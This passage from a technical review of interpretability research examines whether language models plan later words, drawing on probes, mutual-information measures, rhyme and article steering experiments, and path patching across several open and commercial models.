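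This is good evidence that the state at the last token does not determine the animal. It doesn't rule out a choice stored elsewhere in the prompt, because later positions could still attend to the untouched opening of the story and recompute the original animal. Hanna and Ameisen also doubt planning here because the words before the animal don't prepare for a particular one. Many other animals could follow "a small, curious". Ma and Rui report a similar mismatch for rhymes, which probes can decode well at positions where patching has no effect.

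### How far ahead?

In at least some tasks, input size is a simpler explanation than planning for why activations predict the length of a model's reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, the working that a model writes out before its answer, on 12 tasks. One of them, Parity, asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The model works through the list digit by digit, so a longer list means longer reasoning, and activations at the start of the reasoning predicted its length well. Another task, Cycle, asks whether a path connects two points in a graph. The predictions were poor for this task, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path and not on the size of the input.

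Their probe passes an activation through a narrow trained layer and then the model's own frozen unembedding. They used it on Qwen3-32B and on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning, which they treat as an upper bound on planning. In the smaller model, the probe's top five predictions included the true token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy declined for later tokens. Tokens stayed predictable further ahead only in tasks with a repetitive routine, such as Parity.

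The probe could predict the answer to Parity only very late in the reasoning. In the smaller model, it scored 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 after the model had counted the fourth-, third- and second-to-last digits, where guessing gives 0.50. After the last digit, it scored 0.97. Xu and colleagues conclude that models have a myopic horizon. However, the same models answer Parity almost at random when they have to respond without reasoning, so there was probably no answer for a probe to find at the start. The result shows that a model doesn't hold the outcome of a calculation it hasn't done yet. It is weaker evidence about whether a model plans a rhyme or a topic, which it could choose without a long calculation.

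On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe did find the answer early. Even there, it was less accurate than the model answering directly, and Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a rough gist.

Every trained probe adds some computation of its own, and part of a good score may belong to the probe. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, try to avoid this by measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They first train a network to compress a block of activations into one code from a fixed list, without telling it what the codes will be compared with. For two sets of codes $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, they count how often each pair occurs together and compute

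$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}, \qquad \mathrm{nMI} = \frac{I(Z_A; Z_B)}{I_{\max}}$$

The sum is zero if the codes are independent. Normalised mutual information (nMI) is this sum divided by the largest value in the same experiment, so it can only rank distances within that experiment. Here $Z_A$ summarises everything below the last layer at all prompt positions, and $Z_B$ summarises the final-layer state that selects a particular later token.

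Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on text from an artificial grammar and on a path-finding task similar to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, with a fixed start and goal. On the grammar, nMI fell to about a fifth of its starting value over ten tokens. On the path-finding task, when routes had two intermediate nodes, the prompt's code shared more information with the second node than with the first. They compare this to working backwards from the goal, but also mention that the later node may just be less uncertain. When routes had four intermediate nodes, nMI stayed fairly high throughout.

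The same method also applies to routes the model did not take. Each graph had two correct routes and a decoy, which shared no intermediate nodes. For the cases the model solved, the researchers divided the information that the prompt's code shared with the unused correct route by the information it shared with the decoy. For models trained on the next token, this ratio was 7.60 on short routes and 1.45 on long ones, where accuracy was also lower (0.60 against 0.92). So the compressed states retained information that distinguished a valid alternative from an invalid one, though the prompt already contained the connections that make up the alternative.

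A problem with mutual information is that its curve over distance depends on the compressor as well as on the model, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always writes its most probable token, the prompt determines the entire continuation, so the full activations would have the maximum possible mutual information with any later state, however distant. Mutual information can then decline with distance only because compression has discarded something.

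### Predictable without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen give a simple example of how decoding can mislead. Suppose a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe at "4" could easily predict "8" and "10" because the sequence is regular, but the model only has to add two each time, and nothing at "4" needs to represent "10". Researchers can at least check a decoded future chess move against the position on the board, but ordinary text rarely allows such a check.

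The same worry applies to any model whose output follows from its prompt. Write $x$ for the prompt, $h = g(x)$ for the activations and $y = F(x)$ for the continuation. If the activations preserve the prompt, so that $g$ has an inverse, then

$$y = F\big(g^{-1}(h)\big)$$

A powerful enough probe could recover the prompt from the activations and redo the model's work, so it could predict every later token even if the model hadn't computed any of them yet. Successful decoding is more informative when a weak probe can predict later tokens from the activations but an equally weak predictor given only the text can't.

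Researchers can check the first condition by varying the size of the probe. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's next action in a navigation task from the model's activations. A two-layer probe was right 66.49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and a four-layer probe did worse. If the probes had been solving the navigation problem themselves, the larger one should have done better.

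The second condition is harder to meet. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models each write 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". A fifth model marked 23,355 important events and labelled each by whether the change was in a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, the researchers used linear probes to predict the labels of later events. They compared these with linear probes given only a separate text-embedding model's numerical summary of the story so far.

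The table gives average precision, which is higher when a probe ranks the events that have a label above those that don't. The third column compares the probe with a baseline that uses only how common each label is.

| Model | Next event, probe on activations | Gain over label frequency | Gain over best text reader | Events ahead with a significant gain over label frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
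| OLMo | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 | 1–5 |
| Qwen | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 | 1–7 and 9 |
| Gemma | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 | 1–9 |
| Mistral | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 | 1–4 and 6 |

Two or more events ahead, predictions from the activations were never significantly better than those of both main text readers. Anyone who has read about an unresolved quarrel, for example, could guess that more changes in relationships are likely. The usual standard would still count predictions four events ahead as long-range lookahead, since stories averaged about 12 events and four is roughly a third of that. The activations' advantage at the next event is more interesting, though a better text reader might shrink it.

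Jung and colleagues also steered two of the models with the probe's direction for relationship events. In OLMo, fairly strong steering raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24. In Gemma, where the probe was more accurate overall, strong steering in either direction reduced the share and often ruined the text. Jung and colleagues steered at every step of the story, so even the OLMo result doesn't show that a state at the end of one event shapes the next.

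Kirin (2026) ran a similar comparison for correctness in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a model that runs its layers four times for each token. From the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer, a probe predicted whether its answer would be right with a score of 0.758. Chance is 0.5, and the model's confidence in its tokens scored 0.515. Part of the probe's score may reflect the difficulty of the question, so Kirin also compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe still scored the right one higher 74% of the time. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the signal was available in the text.

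### The next word instead of the final answer

A probe trained to predict a model's final answer can also succeed by detecting the word the model is about to write. A model that weighs several options names them, and just before it writes a name, its activations must favour that name. If the name is also the final answer, the probe will score well at that position even if the model has not yet chosen an answer.

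Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished predicting the next candidate a model mentions from predicting its final answer. They used puzzles in which models often mention a wrong candidate first. At the token before that mention, they trained one probe to predict the upcoming candidate and another of the same design to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the second 22.1% (chance was 18.6%). For Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies were 86.7% and 24.0%.

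They also measured the probe's accuracy on the final answer around the point where the model first wrote it in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before that point, the probe was right 18.2% of the time, which is chance. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A researcher looking for delayed effects would want the opposite pattern, with the answer readable while the next token was something else.

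The pattern doesn't always hold. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions, a different probe that could attend to all the text so far recovered the final answer much better than it recovered the next candidate. Han and colleagues can't identify the cause, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed at once.

### A path the model did not take

Probing for something the model will never write keeps upcoming words out of the measurement. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gave Gemma-4-31B-it small graphs with two routes and rewards at the ends, and the model replied with only "A" or "B". From the activations just before the reply, the probe had to identify which of six candidates was the second stop on the rejected route.

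The original plan was to decode the end of the rejected route, but an early check had shown that this was always the place with the smallest reward in the prompt, so a reader could find it without following any route.

Sion fixed the method and the criterion for success in advance and ran the test once on sealed data. A pair of related graphs counted as correct only if the probe was right on both, so guessing would score about 0.028. The probe failed by a wide margin, scoring 0.020 over 293 pairs. A baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's chosen letter, with no activations, scored 0.195.

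The failure turned out to be weak evidence about Gemma, because the probe could not reliably identify even stops that the prompt named outright. It represented each candidate by the embeddings of its label, taken out of context. When Sion instead used the activations at the labels' positions in the prompt, paired accuracy rose to 0.688.

The probe's result does not establish that the model represented the rejected route. Only two stops lay at the second level, one on each route. A simpler decoder, which found the stop on the chosen route and then named the other one, scored 0.818, higher than the probe. The probe might have been doing the same, and no amount of extra data could have ruled this out, because the chosen stop always determined the target.

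In the repaired design, the rejected route forks, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Each pair of graphs swaps these two branches and keeps the chosen route the same. The lines that differ come after the relevant labels in the prompt, so the activations at those labels are bit-for-bit identical in both graphs. A decoder that used only those activations and the chosen letter would give the same answer for both graphs. The correct answer differs between them, so the decoder could be right at most half the time. To do better, the probe needs information about the fork from the activations just before the model's reply.

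At first Sion again counted a pair only if both replies were correct, and took chance to be 0.25. But a decoder with no information about the graphs gets both right half the time if it always gives opposite replies to the two. In simulations, such a decoder met the original criterion for a discovery every time. Sion switched to scoring each graph separately before recording any activations for the new design.

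In the final version, the probe scored 0.521 on the rejected route, which is not distinguishable from 0.50 ($p = 0.18$). When the swapped lines came before the labels, so that the activations at the labels could differ, it scored 0.703. The model may encode how the fork continues while it reads the labels, but that would not show that it follows the rejected route when it chooses. All results from the repaired design are exploratory because Sion never ran that design on a fresh sealed test.

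### What a failed probe can show

The score of 0.521 deserves more attention than the earlier 0.020 because the same kind of probe passed two other tests. It identified the first stop on the chosen route from twelve candidates with 0.886 accuracy and detected how that route continued with 0.756 accuracy. In the first run of the repaired design, the score on the rejected route was also near chance, at 0.479, but the probe identified the first stop with only 0.399 accuracy, so Sion treated the run as inconclusive. A later check at a different layer raised first-stop accuracy to 0.752, still below the required 0.80. The probe reached 0.886 at that layer only when it was trained on more graphs.

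Han and colleagues tested sensitivity more directly by adding an artificial final-answer signal to the activations at the positions where the real answer had been unreadable. Their probe detected it at a tenth of the full strength. The probe can therefore detect that kind of signal, but the model's own representation of the answer might look different. They also tried to repeat their comparison with the probe from the general-knowledge questions, but the version for upcoming mentions didn't train reliably, even though those words were about to appear. Since that version couldn't find information that must have been there, its results aren't evidence about anything else.

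A negative result also covers only the positions and layers that the researcher tried. A probe at "Texas" would miss Austin if the model retrieved it only at "is". A linear probe can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, which the model can still use. Attention can copy it to a later position, where an MLP can decode it.

Small effects remain possible even when the controls succeed. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 families of graphs would detect a true advantage of 0.02 over chance only about 35% of the time, and decided not to run it.

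## Do models plan words ahead, and does the plan cause what they write?

Probes can't show that a model uses what it has stored, so researchers looking for plans also change the representation and check whether the later word changes. Rhyming poems suit these experiments because the rhyme should come at the end of the line, so researchers know which word to watch. The choice between "a" and "an" also suits them because it depends on a word the model has not yet written.

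### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept, at some point after the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned one fit.

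The Austin representation at "Texas" would meet the first condition but not the second, because the only word in between, "is", doesn't depend on the capital. By contrast, a model might continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The choice of "an" over "a" depends on the noun, so a representation of "accountant" that leads the model to write "an" meets both conditions.

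Backward planning always changes at least one word before the planned one, so explaining that earlier word can reveal the plan. This makes backward planning easier to detect than a purely delayed effect. A model that shows no backward planning may still have stored something for later.

### The "rabbit" couplet

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, completes a couplet. They gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", taking the most probable token each time. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, reaching the end of the line before looking for a word that rhymed with "grab it" and fit the subject of carrots.

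To see where "rabbit" came from, they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to replace the model's MLP layers. They used it to build an attribution graph, which maps the features that contributed to an output and the other features they acted through. In the graph, features for the rhyming sound were active at "it". These activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before the second line had begun. The candidate-word features then contributed to features that promote "rabbit", active just before the last word.

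The graph describes the replacement network, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it with interventions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They then suppressed the features for both words and injected a "green" feature from a different poem, trying this at one token after another. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

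These results show forward planning. To look for backward planning, the researchers made another graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features contributed to "like" through features that are usually active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote words that led up to "habit" instead.

Researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. One of the examples they list as a success for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

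The injections show that Haiku can build a line around a word researchers put there, but not how often it chooses a word in advance by itself. Suppression is more informative about that, because it removes something the model had computed. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned.

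The original line and the "habit" line both begin "His hunger was". The "rabbit" features may have shifted the probabilities of those three words a little, but the plan first became visible at the fourth word, which is "like" in the original line. A correct explanation of "like" would have to include "rabbit", while an explanation of "His", the token right after the line break, could leave it out and still be correct.

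### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the Haiku experiment, because the model and its transcoder are private. Hanna and Ameisen used Qwen-3, a family of open models, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote 458 descriptions like the one for "accountant", of which 105 called for "an". All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest never chose "an", the middle two sometimes did, and the largest chose it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

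When given the right article, the small models usually completed the description with the expected noun, so they did not fail because they lacked the noun. On a similar task with "is" and "are", they computed how many animals were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features for the planned noun that were active at "is", before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely on descriptions that a model had completed correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely on descriptions that a model had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", which the models write by default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

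A simpler explanation would be that the direction of the "accountant" feature happens to overlap with the direction that raises the score of "an". Together with a mechanism that promotes both articles, this overlap would be enough to produce the right one. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the changes with all other features frozen, so that the noun features could act on the logits only directly. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the noun features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through other features, probably including the ones they found that promote "a" or "an".

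A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen found similar results for "is 1 dog left", where they consider this explanation much less plausible. The mechanism was less reliable in other languages. In Spanish, no model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and few noun features were active. Chinese requires a particular measure word before many nouns, much like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When the researchers swapped noun features between ten Chinese sentences, the measure word changed to match in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

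Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three other models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They first examined how a model represents the sound of a word it knows only as text. In each model's token embeddings, the vectors that enter its first layer, a single direction separates words that start with a vowel sound from words that start with a consonant sound. They fitted this direction on words whose spelling matches their sound, and it correctly classified at least 95% of exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

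Next they invented tokens that differed only along this direction, put them in a Chinese sentence and had the models translate it. As an invented noun moved towards the vowel end, the preferred article shifted from "a" to "an". The models had not seen these tokens in training, so they could not have memorised which article goes with them.

In free writing, the model has to anticipate the noun, whereas in translation the prompt already contains it. To study free writing, Kim and Lee adapted the method of Pal and colleagues and trained a linear map from the state where the model chooses the article to the state one position later, where it chooses the following word. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included the actual word about 90% of the time. They again tested only predictable passages, where the model's first choices for both words were correct.

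Call the map's matrix at layer $\ell$ $W_\ell$ and the vowel direction $d$. Kim and Lee constrained the matrix so that its transpose reverses the map, which gives them a direction at the earlier position for "the coming word starts with a vowel sound":

$$s_\ell = \frac{W_\ell^\top d}{\lVert W_\ell^\top d\rVert}$$

They replaced the state's component along $s_\ell$ with the average value it has before the other article. In the most effective layers, this switched the model's choice in 84% to 90% of cases.

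This is expected if the model predicts the noun and picks an article to suit it. But in late layers, $s_\ell$ could also overlap with the direction that raises the score of "an" itself, and the intervention would then flip the article without changing any prediction of the noun. The frozen-feature test in Qwen-3 addresses this possibility more directly. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they have not identified the exact computations behind the choice.

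Their models were small, yet each produced "an" in the 1,000 ordinary Wikipedia passages used to test switching from "an" to "a". The smallest Qwen-3 models never produced "an" when completing one-sentence definitions. The model size at which this ability appears therefore seems to depend on the task.

### Steering towards a new rhyme

The choice of article depends on the word that follows, so a plan for that word affects the next token. A rhyming word, however, may come most of a line after it is planned. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and had the Qwen-3 models complete them. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, apparently without much preparation. Attribution graphs showed few signs of a plan at the start of the second line. Towards its end, features that recognise an approaching line ending caused the model to attend back to the last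 word of the first line. Features for the rhyming sound at that word then activated similar features at the current position.

They then tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme sound by −3 and added the features for another couplet's rhyme sound at seven times their original strength. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning.

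Backward planning would also require the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen cut the last word from the original line and from the steered line, and had the steered model finish both. It produced the new rhyme equally often for both, so the steered line suited the new rhyme no better than the original did. Without steering, the models finished the steered line with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering did change the words in the middle, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling would explain.

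The sound features are a fairly good example of a delayed effect, since the model computes them in one line and uses them near the end of the next. But they describe a word already in the text. When the first line ends with "stayed" and the second with "laid", the model may have looked up the sound of "stayed" when it needed a rhyme, without having chosen "laid" beforehand.

In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active before the model wrote a short phrase like "in the night". They used these features to steer models that were continuing fragments of children's stories. At best, about 10% of the largest model's outputs made sense, contained the word and had a preceding phrase adapted to it.

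Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found signs of planning in all of them. Their method needs no transcoder. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they compute

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{pain}} - \bar h_{\text{sick}})$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average activation at one layer and position over 85 first lines with that rhyme. They add $s$ at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and use whichever layer and position works best.

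They measure forward planning by how often the steered line ends in the new rhyme. Nearly all the models did this about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering. To measure backward planning, they delete the first line and the last word of the second, then have the model supply that word again. If the rest of the line leads up to a rhyme, the model should still produce that rhyme more often than chance. Every model passed this test on its own unsteered lines. After steering, the lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. For example, one model continued "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

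Part of the conflict with the Qwen-3 result comes from differences between the two tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so its last word still favoured the old rhyme when they turned steering off. When they left steering on, it favoured the new rhyme. Either influence could hide a modest contribution from the words leading up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, which makes their test more sensitive. It is also easier to pass, because a short phrase just before the rhyme, such as "in a golden" before "light", can be enough. The steering vector may also carry some of the subject matter of the lines it was derived from. A line about light could then suggest "light" as its last word even if the model had not planned a rhyme.

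The model had planned a particular word in Haiku, but in most of the experiments by Maar and colleagues it had planned a rhyming sound, so their claim about models with a billion parameters is mostly about rhyme. When they tried to steer between "light" and "night", which rhyme with each other, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

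However, it also covers answers to questions. Steering at the end of a question towards a noun like "whale" or "elephant" shifted the balance of "a" and "an" in all 23 models. Shifting the frequency is easier than choosing "an" correctly, and the prompts included an example of each article.

Steering might change only the article, which would then restrict the noun. Maar and colleagues tested this with arithmetic questions about lost keys, where Gemma 3 27B had to write "are 3". On one question, steering produced "is" in 93% of samples and the answer "1" in 58%. When they instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have affected the number other than through the verb, although it rarely changed the answer on other questions.

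### When a delayed effect counts as improvisation

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed a procedure for telling planning from improvisation in any text, and applied it to Gemma-2 2B. A feature counts as planning if it passes two tests:

- Future-token encoding: when a researcher multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding, a later word of the output is among the highest-scoring tokens.
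- Precursor influence: subtracting the feature changes the token the model is about to write, changes at least one more word before the later one, and removes the later word from the output.

Testing every feature at every position would take about four million trials per prompt, so the procedure starts with the 20,000 to 30,000 features that best explain the current token and discards the rest. It then keeps those that encode a later word, subtracts them in groups, and works back to the earliest feature that the later word depends on. Finally, it looks for features that affect the later word but nothing before it, and labels them improvisation.

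The Austin representation would get that label too, because it has no part in predicting "is". A representation with a purely delayed effect can't count as planning under this definition, however early the model computes it. A representation of a rhyming sound could also fail the first test, which is for a whole word. In Qwen-3, for instance, separate features represent the vowel and the final consonant.

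Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma the same first line about the carrot, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both tests at any point in the line. Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion, such as "had to". This is good evidence that Gemma did not choose its earlier words to lead to "habit", as Haiku did with "rabbit", though it comes from a single poem.

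They also ran the procedure on 60 short programming tasks that instruction-tuned Gemma solves. It found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave no clear label to the other 36. Some cases were ambiguous because the later word was already in the prompt, or because subtracting the features turned the output into nonsense. In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. It wrote a comma after the list's name so that it could add a sorting rule containing that "1". When they suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

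Some of the 13 cases may be false positives. In a task about a mathematical formula, the earliest "planning" feature for a "2" in the answer was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. Only one round of attention comes before that point, so the model is unlikely to have worked out the formula by then. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features pass both tests even though only one of each feature's top ten tokens is relevant.

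The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It still showed signs of planning on some of the tasks it failed. On the formula task, it had features for the correct "2" and for a competing minus sign, and it gave the right formula once the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans that the base model can already form.

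### The last word or the line break?

The models also store the rhyme at different positions. The table shows whether a change at each position altered the rhyme of the next line. It draws on patching experiments from *Where's the Plan?* and steering experiments by Lindsey and colleagues and by Maar and colleagues.

| Model | Change at the last word of the first line | Change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
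| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No effect (word features only) | New rhyme |
| Gemma 3 27B | New rhyme | New rhyme |
| Gemma 2 9B | New rhyme | New rhyme |
| Qwen3 32B | New rhyme | Almost no effect |
| Llama 3.1 70B | New rhyme | Almost no effect |

The result for Haiku's last word is less informative than it looks, because the researchers moved features for whole words, while the graph suggests that the features at "it" represent a sound. Changing the sound features might well have changed the rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to each position in turn. The model still rhymed when it could attend to either position but failed when it could attend to neither, so altering only one position can leave the rhyme unchanged.

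In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for Haiku's mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the main test, the models wrote 8,640 lines, and Jacopin steered at the line break in most of them. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change to match. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected "around" but keeps the poem's original rhyme. The intervention strongly affected the next token but did not change the planned one, whereas a delayed effect would do the opposite.

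Jacopin had selected features whose directions promote particular words, but a plan might use other features, so a second experiment did not rely on features. It used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and copied the whole state at the line break, in every layer, from one poem to the other. Gemma 2 2B then wrote the source poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copy. This difference is not statistically significant, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

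Jacopin considers three explanations: the models may be too small to plan a rhyme, they may store the plan in a form that the features don't capture, or they may improvise. The copying experiment is evidence against a hidden plan at the line break. However, it left the last word of the third line unchanged, so the models could still get the original rhyme from that word at later positions, as Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B seem to do.

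## Can path patching trace the route from an early position to a later word?

Replacing the model's state at a line break can show that a later rhyme depends on that state, but not which parts of the model carry the information forward. Path patching can help identify those parts because it lets a change travel along one chosen route and blocks the others. Researchers developed it to explain single next-token predictions, and in that form it can't detect an effect that appears only after the next token.

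### The algorithm

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They paired each sentence of this kind with a version containing three unrelated names, where nothing favours "Mary". To test whether one attention head (the sender) directly affects another component (the receiver), they take five steps:

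1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the altered one, and save all activations.
2. Prepare another run on the original sentence. Fix the output of every head at its original value, except for the sender, which gets its value from the altered sentence.
3. Carry out this run and let the MLPs recompute. The sender's change can now travel along the residual stream and through MLPs, but not through any other head.
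4. Save what the receiver would have computed in this run.
5. Run the original sentence once more, insert the saved value at the receiver, let everything after it react, and measure the logits.

The score is the change in the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John", averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs. If the receiver is the final residual stream at the last position, the score measures the sender's direct effect on the next token. Wang and colleagues started with this receiver and found three heads that copy the right name into the output. They then made the queries of those three heads the receiver, found the heads that influence those queries, and continued backwards until they had a circuit of 26 heads.

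Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single links to any set of complete paths. In a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input, the input $x$ reaches the output by four paths. Numbering the copies of $x$ keeps them apart:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

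A researcher who thinks that only some paths matter gives those the original text $x_r$ and all the others a different text $x_c$. Write $G$ for the ordinary model, $G_H$ for the model with its inputs split in this way, and $\delta$ for a measure of how far two outputs differ. The hypothesis then gets the score

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)}$$

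One of their test cases has a route that crosses positions. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" because "athan" followed "N" earlier in the text. In the simplest account, a first-layer head at the first "athan" stores the information that the previous token was "N". When "N" appears again, a second-layer head uses its keys to find this information and copies "athan" into the prediction.

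Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account on a two-layer model without MLPs. On a scale where zero means treating the relevant second-layer heads as unimportant, the simplest version of the account scored 28%, and a version with several extra paths through the first layer scored 49%. So even the extended version left about half of the effect unexplained, though the mechanism is well known and the model is tiny.

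### Why a purely delayed effect scores zero

If an MLP at "Texas" retrieves Austin, path patching from that MLP to the logits at "Texas" correctly gives an effect of zero, because the prediction of "is" doesn't depend on the capital.

Measuring the logits one position later, at "is", doesn't solve the problem. Step 2 fixes the output of every head there, so no change at "Texas" can reach that position, and the MLPs at "is" receive the same input as before. The procedure therefore gives a score of exactly zero to any sender at an earlier position, however much the model relies on it.

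Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, got the same zero by accident while using gradients to estimate each head's effect. A programming error had cut every path through later attention layers, so the estimates for all positions before the last were zero, which revealed the error. On one test document, the estimates correlated with exact measurements at 0.36 with the paths cut and 0.84 with them intact.

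To detect a delayed effect, a researcher has to change the receiver, the route and the score. The receiver has to be the keys and values that a head at a later position reads. In the Texas sentence, the route would run from the MLP at "Texas", through a head at "is", to the logits at "is". The score would compare "Austin" with "Salem", the answer from a matching sentence about Oregon.

Path patching has to specify a position as well as a layer for each sender and receiver, because the same head might fetch Austin at "is" and do something unrelated two words later. The two texts so have to line up token by token, which is why Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are one token long.

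The text between the early position and the later word is harder to handle. If the researcher keeps it fixed, it may already lead up to the original ending. If the model writes it freely, the two versions no longer line up, since one may reach its rhyme after six words and the other after nine. The researcher then has to sample many lines and count how many end as predicted.

### From the rhyme word to the line break in Gemma-3-27B

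*Where's the Plan?* combines these approaches. Ma and Rui end their path at the line break, whose position is known, and then let the model generate text.

They began by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families write new ones. They then used linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's state at the last word of the first line, at the line break, or at a position in the second line. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. At that distance, these probes did far better than the probes for ordinary text, which had only matched predictions based on word frequencies.

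Probes at the line break also did better than probes just after it, although the later position is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clearly above zero only in the largest models. Ma and Rui point out that the line break may simply attend to the rhyme word and so contain information about it that later computation doesn't use.

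The experiment used five pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". In both prompts, the second line begins "and hoped that". The experiment copied the state at one position from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt and sampled 20 endings for each pair. A successful ending was "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The words right after the line break are fixed, so a change there can't work by altering the next word. Its effect must first travel through attention to reach the rhyme.

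The table gives the percentage of lines that used the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the state in every layer at once.

| Model | State replaced at the last word | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
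| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

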